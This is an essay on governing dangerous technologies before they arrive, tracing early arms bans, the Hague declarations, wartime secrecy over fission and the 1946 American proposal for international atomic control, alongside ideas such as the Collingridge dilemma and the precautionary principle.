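# Governing destructive technologies before they arrive: prohibition, monitoring and coordination from 1868 to 2026

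## What it means to govern a technology before it arrives

Preemptive governance means setting up rules or institutions for a technology before it exists or is widely used. Most regulation comes later. Car makers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust, and airlines grew safer partly because investigators kept studying accidents. Learning this way harms people, but the harm is limited, and the survivors can use what they have learned.

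Trial and error may not work for some technologies, because the first failure could also be the last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002) about dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that humans have always managed hazards by trial and error, but that with these dangers there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but if the fear had been correct, nobody would have survived to learn from the test. Bostrom later coined the term "black ball" for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

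Very few of the technologies that governments have tried to restrain early come near this standard. Exploding bullets and blinding lasers are cruel, but nobody expected them to end civilisation. The older cases matter because they make up most of the record of how early rules fare.

### Three moments for making a rule

In a seminar at the University of Oxford, Neil Renic, who researches the regulation of armed conflict, said that states can regulate a weapon before anyone has used it in battle, while its use is new and still limited, or after long and widespread use. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers came before anyone had used them in battle, while the ban on anti-personnel landmines came in the 1990s, after armies had been laying them for decades.

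Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on, are now in limited use. Armed forces use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026). In June 2026 the ICRC warned that the risks will be far harder to contain once such weapons are in wide use. Preemptive governance covers the periods before use and during limited use, so it excludes the landmine ban, which came after landmines were already in wide use.

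Acting early is politically difficult because campaigners have no victims to point to and governments have other priorities. New rules on weapons sometimes need what Renic calls "shock", a practical demonstration of harm that makes the problem look urgent, and there is none before first use. A rule can therefore come too early as well as too late. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), Renic argued that the best opportunity comes when a battle-ready version of the weapon looks imminent, because states that had dismissed it as science fiction then start to take it seriously and still have a little time to act.

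### Six tools

Proposals since 1868 draw on a fairly small set of tools. A *prohibition* bans developing, possessing or using a technology, and is meant to last. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A *moratorium* is a pause that ends on a stated date or once a stated condition is met. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. They then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules, as the legal scholar Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

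*Monitoring* means watching the materials, equipment or people that a dangerous project would need. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear plants are not supplying a weapons programme. *International control* goes further and transfers the dangerous work from individual countries to an international body. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the atomic activities most useful for making bombs.

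*Differential technological development* is Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that defences come first. In biology, he suggested, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons. He reasoned that bans are weak because somebody will probably build a technology if it promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. But governments may still be able to influence which technologies arrive first.

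The most extreme tool is *preemptive action*, the use of force or sabotage to stop another party from building a dangerous technology. In 1981, for example, Israel's air force bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started up. Bostrom argued that states should be ready to take such action as a last resort. He imagined that a laboratory had built a machine that could assemble a large range of objects atom by atom, when designs for destructive self-copying devices were already on the internet and no defence existed. In that case, responsible states would restrict the machine temporarily, monitor its use and press others to join them. If persuasion failed, they would use force, but no more than the purpose required. Bostrom even argued that a state's decision to press ahead without adequate regulation would by itself count as aggression. His argument depends on his assumptions, above all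 that everyone can see how dangerous the technology is and how soon it will spread, which real governments seldom know.

### The Collingridge dilemma

That ignorance is half of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, by the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), explains his argument that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm and be able to change it. Collingridge thought that people rarely have both the knowledge and the ability at once.

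A technology is easy to change at the start, when designs still vary and few livelihoods depend on any of them. But its effects depend on how people will come to use it, which nobody can know yet. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were plain, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. At that stage, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Parson stresses that by the time the evidence is in, the technology has acquired a political constituency that will fight to keep it.

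Policymakers now face a similar problem with AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions that they could easily correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and put it right at little cost. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they would not come to rely on any one. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice.

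Croy found a gap in Collingridge's case for keeping technologies correctable. Doing so costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy's solution was to treat prediction as a matter of degree. The electric car was also a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

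Croy seems right about this, and early governance depends on it, because if nobody could foresee anything, there would be no reason to restrain one invention rather than another. Collingridge's remedy also assumes that people survive their mistakes, and this second limit matters more for the worst technologies. Where a single error could be final, correction comes too late, so decisions have to rest on whatever foresight is available.

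Some harms are easier to foresee than others. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the dilemma real but often milder than Collingridge's wording suggests. If a new machine does its damage in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, regulators can predict the harm without fully understanding the machine. The effects of some weapons can also be predicted before they are used in battle, such as the damage a powerful laser does to an eye. Dangers that arise in the laboratory itself may be very poorly understood, but they are unusually easy to control because public agencies fund much of the work and the researchers are few and mostly know one another. This helps explain why biologists could agree on a pause. There is less reason to expect such agreement where private firms fund the research and compete to finish it.

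### Two forms of precaution

Governments still have to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The best-known approach is the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong form.

The standard statement of the weak form, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. It reads: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." The wording leaves room for a government that wants to do very little, because the threat has to be grave, the measures have to be worth their cost, and states are to act "according to their capabilities".

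The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines it in two steps. Regulation applies by default when an activity or product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. The proponent then has to overcome that presumption. Sachs's working example is drug approval in the United States, where a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new drug. When Sachs wrote, American law on industrial chemicals instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance.

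In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the group's view that people should take measures with the Rio text, which only ruled out uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. The United Nations' earlier World Charter for Nature (1982) went further still. It states, in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute article, that "the activities should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the possible harms.

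The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong form of the principle because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. It is also hard to apply to weapons. A drug company can try to show that its product is safe, but a weapon is supposed to do harm, so the argument is about which harms are acceptable and who may inflict them. Requiring proof of safety makes more sense for research and for civilian technologies with a dangerous side. Even then, some authority must have the power to refuse permission, and there is usually no such authority over sovereign states.

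### Promises between rivals

States therefore have to rely on promises to one another. Suppose two rivals each promise not to build a certain weapon. Both would rather that neither had it than that both did, but each would be in the most danger if it kept its promise while the other cheated. If neither can see what the other is doing, even an honest government has a reason to start a secret programme as insurance, and it knows that its rival has the same reason. *Verification*, the means by which the parties check on one another, makes restraint a reasonable risk. It also has to work fast enough to prevent *breakout*, in which one party leaves or breaks the agreement and acquires the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

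How reliable verification must be depends on how much damage one violation can do. Bostrom noted that imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because small violations do little damage. But a single violation could be fatal if it involved a device that copies itself in the wild.

Most technology is also *dual-use*, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Sometimes the two are easy to tell apart. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 without inspections, because merchant ships have nothing like a battleship's guns and armour. The uses of uranium are harder to tell apart. The same plant can enrich it for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside.

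Inspectors who go inside may learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. This risk is tolerable at nuclear plants, which are fairly separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry, but satellites are not separate in this way. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and inspections close enough to determine which was intended could have exposed military and commercial secrets. This problem contributed to the failure of all three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union held between 1978 and 1989.

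### What to ask of each case

The absence of a catastrophe does not show whether the people who made a rule foresaw the danger correctly. No catastrophe followed the recombinant DNA experiments, or the particle collisions that a few experts had thought might destroy the Earth. Parson points out that this record is consistent with either sound judgement or luck.

A rule's specificity matters because "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover many activities with very different risks, and a rule aimed at the name can catch harmless work while missing the dangerous kind. According to Parson, research advances easily sidestepped clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.

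Assessing a rule means asking whether the other parties could detect a breach in time to act on it, and who had reason to break the rule. A state that expects little from a weapon gives up little by renouncing it, so its later restraint is weak evidence that the rule worked. A rule is tested harder when a party believes that the forbidden technology would win it a war or a market.

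## Weapons banned before they were used, 1868–1915

In 1863 Russian military engineers invented a bullet that exploded on hard targets, for use against ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on soft targets, so it could go off inside a person, according to the Swedish legal website lagen.nu in its notes on the *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Russia was willing to give up the bullet if its rivals did the same, and in 1868 it called a conference of military delegates in St Petersburg. Watts (2015) notes in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that many lawyers regard the resulting declaration as the first multilateral treaty against a weapon.

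In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the parties promised not to fire any explosive or inflammable projectile lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. The parties reasoned in the preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. They considered weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, contrary to the laws of humanity because such weapons go beyond that aim.

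The weight limit applied this reasoning by separating bullets from artillery shells. A shell can disable several men at once, so its explosion has a military purpose. A rifle bullet usually hits one man, and an ordinary bullet is enough to put him out of action. An exploding bullet makes him suffer more and gives the army that shot him almost no additional advantage.

The promise lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the war, and it never applied to colonial campaigns against peoples who had not signed. Armies mostly kept it within those limits. The main exception came in the First World War, when British pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at German airships because ordinary bullets passed through the gasbags without igniting the hydrogen. Lawyers now generally read the rule as a ban on using exploding bullets against people.

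### Russia's attempt to freeze invention

At a peace conference of 26 countries in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a far broader ban, under which armies and fleets would adopt no new kinds of firearm, no new explosives and no stronger powders. According to the historian William Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908), delegates could not agree on what "new" meant. A Russian captain said that it covered entirely new types but not improvements, and a French admiral replied that a new type of cannon was only an old type, gradually modified.

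The Russians then proposed exact limits on the calibre, length and muzzle velocity of naval guns, to last three or five years. Seven states voted for these limits on condition that every state accepted them, and the United States, Germany and Italy voted against. A proposal to ban submarine torpedo boats split the delegates ten to nine. Several small countries defended the submarine as a weapon for weaker states.

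The vote on automatic rifles is especially useful evidence because inventors had developed the rifles but no army had yet adopted them. Nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, reports in *The Peace Conference at The Hague* (1900) that Russia was the only great power willing to accept restrictions on making weapons more efficient.

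Only three bans on particular weapons survived, in separate declarations on expanding bullets, projectiles dropped from balloons, and projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Britain signed none of them in 1899, and the United States signed only the one on balloons. Like the 1868 declaration, each applied only between its parties and stopped applying if a state outside the declaration joined the war.

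### Expanding bullets

Expanding bullets were already in service. British India made them at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta. Their hard jacket left a little of the soft core bare at the tip, so the bullet spread out in the body. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that the army needed them because its new rifle's small, fully jacketed bullet often failed to stop a charge. He said that in one campaign in India, a man pierced five times by fully jacketed bullets still walked to a British hospital some distance away.

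Ardagh also pointed out that nobody had objected on humanitarian grounds to the much larger bullets of older muskets. Finabel (2026), a European army organisation, notes that these older bullets were usually soft lead and also tended to expand on impact. Ardagh blamed the Dum Dum's bad reputation on experiments at Tübingen in Germany, where a professor had tested a different bullet with far more of its lead exposed.

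Captain William Crozier, an American artillery expert, wanted to ban all bullets that inflicted needlessly cruel wounds, with no description of their construction. The committee kept its technical description and approved it by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. The final *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" and gives partly covered or notched jackets as examples.

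Crozier reasonably worried that manufacturers could design around a description of the banned bullets. But his wording would have let each army decide whether its bullets were too cruel, and Ardagh was already insisting that the Dum Dum was not. Watts finds the same weakness in the general principle against unnecessary suffering, which nearly every state accepts but which is too vague to restrain them much.

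Britain and Portugal joined in August 1907, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, which holds the official list of parties. The United States never joined. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2011) calls the treaty effective because states have widely followed it and no proven violation was known. In a Hoover Institution essay, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco is more critical, pointing out that enforcement was weak and that many colonial powers claimed the ban applied only to wars among Europeans. Both assessments can be right, because the treaty did not protect the people against whom Britain was using the bullets. In 1899 a Dutch delegate even tried to persuade the British to sign by telling them they could keep their bullets for colonial wars.

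### A five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Armies had balloons in 1899 but hardly any way to attack with them. Austria had sent paper balloons carrying explosives over Venice during its siege of the city in 1849. They did little damage, and some blew back and exploded over the Austrian troops, according to the military lawyer Ted Richard in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

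A subcommittee at The Hague first voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. A week later Crozier, who had voted for it, asked the delegates to limit the ban to five years. He said it made sense to forbid bombing from existing balloons, because they carried little and could not be steered, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But a better airship might one day strike the point that decided a battle, and so shorten the war and spare people elsewhere. Nobody yet knew how the technology would develop, he argued, and states could extend the ban if it still looked bad in five years. According to Hull, Crozier urged, "Let us confine our action within the limits of our knowledge." Russia proposed ten years without success, and the conference unanimously adopted five.

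The moratorium in the 1899 balloon declaration was a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it set a date for correcting any mistake. However, renewing it required a new agreement at a time when the weapon might have become worth having. The declaration's wording was broad enough, since it also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", but the ban expired in September 1905.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could be steered. During the conference, delegates heard that a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour and that the French prime minister had flown around Paris for two hours in another airship. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years, and Britain had the term changed to last until the end of a third peace conference. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan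 abstained because the great powers disagreed, and it saw little use in binding itself towards some of them while it had to prepare for air war against the others.

Several governments had changed sides since 1899 as their prospects in air warfare changed. Russia, which had proposed the original ban, voted against renewing it because it now had a fast-growing airship programme. Britain had refused to sign in 1899, but by 1907 it feared bombing and had almost no military aircraft, so it led the effort to extend the ban. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the new declaration, according to an introduction by the legal scholars Schindler and Toman reproduced on lagen.nu.

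France preferred to treat attacks from the air like any other attack. The conference adopted its suggestion to add the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. The rule applied to any weapon, so new aircraft did not make it obsolete. But it gave large cities little protection, because an attacker could usually claim they were defended.

In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration, so the bombing did not breach it. The declaration did not apply in the First World War either, because France, Germany and Russia had not joined it, and by 1918 the main belligerents had bombed one another's cities. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

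The ban nevertheless remains law for the states that joined it. The third peace conference, due around 1914 or 1915, never met because of the war, so the ban has never expired. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Britain, China and the United States among the parties and records no withdrawals. India and Pakistan confirmed in 1950 that they had inherited the obligation from Britain, and Fiji did the same in 1973.

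This hardly mattered until recently, but Ukraine has been sending balloons with explosives and satellite-guided release triggers against Russia. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is a party to the declaration, although China and the United States are. Richard argues that it could bind those two in a war against each other, as long as no country outside the declaration joined in. China may not consider itself bound by a treaty from its imperial era. Richard advises the United States to withdraw formally, so that it can use such balloons without anyone accusing it of breaking the law.

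### The gas rule and Ypres

Of the three weapons, only the gas shell did not yet exist in usable form. The Russians proposed banning it after failing to win a wider ban on new explosives. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, so they narrowed the proposal to shells designed to spread it. The parties to the final *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

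Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval strategist, voted against the ban on gas shells at every stage. He argued that no one had tested such a shell properly, so no one could know whether it would be decisive or needlessly cruel. He said people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, but now used them without scruple. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking men with gas while accepting that a torpedo could drown four or five hundred sailors at night. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, answered this last argument in his diary, writing that torpedoes hit warships, while gas bombs might kill huge numbers of women and children in towns.

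Mahan and Crozier belonged to the same delegation and knew equally little about the new weapons. Crozier thought their ignorance justified a temporary ban, but Mahan thought it ruled out any ban until somebody had built the weapon. Mahan's approach faces the Collingridge dilemma, because by then some army would own the shell and have reasons to keep it.

Britain at first refused to sign because the vote was not unanimous, but it joined in 1907. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that every country at war was a party by April 1915, so unlike the balloon ban, the rule did not fail for lack of members.

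The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914, German forces fired shells containing both shrapnel and an irritant powder at Neuve-Chapelle, so spreading the irritant was arguably not the shells' sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Defenders of the attack argued that it was legal because a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile.

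The 1899 ban referred only to shells, so its literal wording supported the argument that it did not cover gas released from cylinders. But the Hague rules on land warfare separately forbade poison and poisoned weapons, and the delegates of 1899 had objected to death by asphyxiation, which is the same whether the gas comes from a shell or a cylinder. The delegates had written about shells because they expected armies to deliver gas that way.

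The loophole made the first use of gas easier to defend, but the later shelling suggests that the armies would have used gas without it. British troops released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September, and from 1916 both sides fired shells filled mainly with poison gas, which the declaration plainly covered. By then each side could justify its own gas as retaliation. In 1917 the declaration lapsed by its own terms when the United States, still not a party, entered the war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol dropped the reference to projectiles and banned the use of poisonous gases in war, though it still let states stockpile them.

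### Why the bullet bans lasted

People can evade a rule tied to one technical form by using another, as they did with gas cylinders. The ban on expanding bullets is also technical, but it lasted, partly because it first describes the effect on the body and gives jacket designs only as examples. The balloon ban also covered more than one technical form, but this didn't help once the leading air powers had refused to join.

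Military value explains more. Watts counts effectiveness among the qualities that determine whether a weapon can be regulated. This reasoning becomes circular if we infer that a weapon had little value because armies did without it. The 1899 votes partly avoid this problem because governments showed what they valued before anyone knew which bans would last. They refused limits on better guns, explosives and rifles, and accepted limits on balloons that could not drop bombs accurately and shells that nobody had made. Britain wanted expanding bullets mainly for colonial wars, where the ban would not have stopped it from using them.

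Low military value explains why governments accepted these bans better than it explains why some of them lasted. Balloons and gas looked nearly worthless in 1899. Within sixteen years, engineers had built aircraft that could bomb a target, and armies stuck in trenches were desperate for anything that might break the enemy's line. Special bullets were much less likely to become more valuable, because ordinary bullets already did most of what an army needed. Exploding bullets became more useful only against airships, and armies used them for that purpose.

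The bans that lasted were also the less preemptive ones. Exploding and expanding bullets both existed when governments banned them, so the delegates had a fair idea of what they were giving up. They were guessing about bombing and gas, and both turned out to be far more useful than the delegates expected.

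## Secrecy and international control of the atom, 1939–1949

The delegates at The Hague tried to ban weapons that engineers had built or could at least describe. In 1939 a few physicists tried to act earlier, by keeping secret the science that might lead to an atomic bomb, but they failed. After the United States had built and used the bomb, its government proposed handing the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority, but that effort also failed.

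### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a bomb since 1933. He realised that if a neutron broke up an atom's nucleus and released two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on, in a chain reaction that would release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. He expected little support, predicting that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" (quoted by the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, 1976), which is the dilemma Collingridge described in his book 45 years later.

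Szilard's British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money from the patent, and disliked secrecy in science.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction in uranium might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

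On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (also known as Joliot-Curie), who led a rival team in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promised to cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Joliot's team did not reply. Szilard's letter looked like one man's private worry, and a letter Fermi sent Joliot two days later about his own fission work did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission released neutrons.

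Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. German troops had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the papers.

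By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, so the plan now depended mainly on the French.

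Joliot replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and then cabled that he would publish. He believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power long before any bomb. If his team waited while others published, it could lose the credit and therefore the money for power research. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that came, as far as he knew, from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A news agency had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington physicists had already announced the French result. In a later letter to Szilard, he accepted an agreement in principle but wrote that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. The Hague bans had a similar weakness, since they lapsed once a state outside them joined the war.

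On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. Weart links this paper to the start of official research in Britain and Germany, where physicists wrote to their governments about it. Ord (2022) concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that nobody could have contained the news after the French papers.

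Silence might have delayed these programmes, but probably not for long. Ord writes that once news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. A pact among four countries could not have stopped a physicist in Germany from having the same idea. Szilard also could not know in 1939 how hard a bomb would be to build. Bostrom later developed a thought experiment about "easy nukes" from that uncertainty.

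### The American censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while journals in the neutral United States continued to publish on it. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the journal to delay publication. He recalls in *Reminiscences* that he also used the paper to pressure the government, by proposing to publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action on the research.

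In May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June two physicists in California, who had not seen the connection with fission, published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

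Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then joined a committee on scientific publications at the National Research Council. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His group passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Authors would receive credit later, with the original date on their papers. Within a few weeks this voluntary system, run without the government, covered all American fission research.

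Breit's plan closely resembled the one that had failed a year earlier. But German armies were now defeating France, and physicists who had disliked secrecy changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed editors in only one country to agree. His success is therefore weak evidence that scientists would censor themselves across borders in peacetime.

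The best-known secret of 1940 concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, so graphite might work. Szilard suggested withholding the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who headed the physics department, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

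Weart argues that this decision might have changed the course of the war. German physicists concluded from their own tests that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by Patrick Park's team at Princeton, disputes this account. It argues that the German graphite really was impractical because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any Fermi considered. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary of the research from the journal EPJ H, adds that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as well. The Americans succeeded because later that year they found an exceptionally pure source of petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania.

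Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have had to obtain it, so secrecy probably mattered less than Weart thought. Secrecy also misled friendly researchers in Britain, who dismissed carbon too because they did not have the figure. The halt in Western publishing on fission also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who warned Stalin in 1942 that Western physicists must be working on a bomb.

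### The Franck Report

Some scientists wanted governments to agree on control before the bomb was ready. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the government that other countries could catch up within four years.

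Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on plutonium for the bomb, made the fullest case for acting before the bomb's first use. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard. In the Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, they argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. They thought a rival might overcome the American lead in three or four years, and that a bigger stockpile would not protect a country whose people and factories were crowded into a few large cities.

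The Franck committee argued that only an international agreement with effective controls could prevent an arms race, and that such an agreement would require trust. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If the government saw no hope of agreement, the committee advised it to put off even a demonstration, because the race would begin as soon as others knew that the bomb worked.

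Later that month four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have made agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. This fits the Franck committee's warning, but an explosion in a desert might have had the same effect on him. The bombing of Hiroshima also helped the case for control by showing everyone what the weapon did to a city, which provided the "shock" that Renic thinks new rules sometimes need. Zaidi and Dafoe think that fear of the bomb, together with exhaustion after the war, led governments to consider proposals that would normally have looked naive.

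### A design for international control

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare an American proposal, and the committee appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer, chaired the board. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its leading physicist.

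*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone could not provide security while countries ran their own atomic plants, though its consultants wrote that they had begun by looking for a way to make inspection work. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to check what a government was doing with lawful material in a lawful plant. Rivalry would also tempt governments to cheat. The consultants doubted that an agency that only policed others could attract good scientists, and without them its inspectors would soon know too little to recognise a new way to make a bomb.

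The consultants proposed forbidding countries to carry out the dangerous activities for any purpose. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns very little if the country is allowed to mine for peaceful uses. But if only an international agency could mine uranium, they thought, the opening of any other mine would itself be a "red light", even without evidence that the owner intended to make a bomb.

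The consultants called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of the main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. This covered mining and refining uranium, enriching it (raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form used in bombs), making plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. "Safe" activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and running small reactors that could not make enough material for a weapon. The consultants rejected a complete international monopoly because they expected people to resent it and evade it.

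The consultants also classed some power stations as safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel. Denaturing meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another form of the same element, so that it still worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. They estimated that a country that took the fuel from one of these stations would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. But only the dangerous plants could make this fuel, and those plants would generate about half of all nuclear power.

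An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would take over the dangerous work. The consultants described an Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, another possible source of bomb material. It would operate the mines, the refineries and the large production plants, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Countries and companies would lease denatured fuel from it, and its engineers would visit their reactors both to give advice and to check for misuse. If the Authority suspected illegal work at a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no country could discover a new kind of bomb before the Authority knew it was possible.

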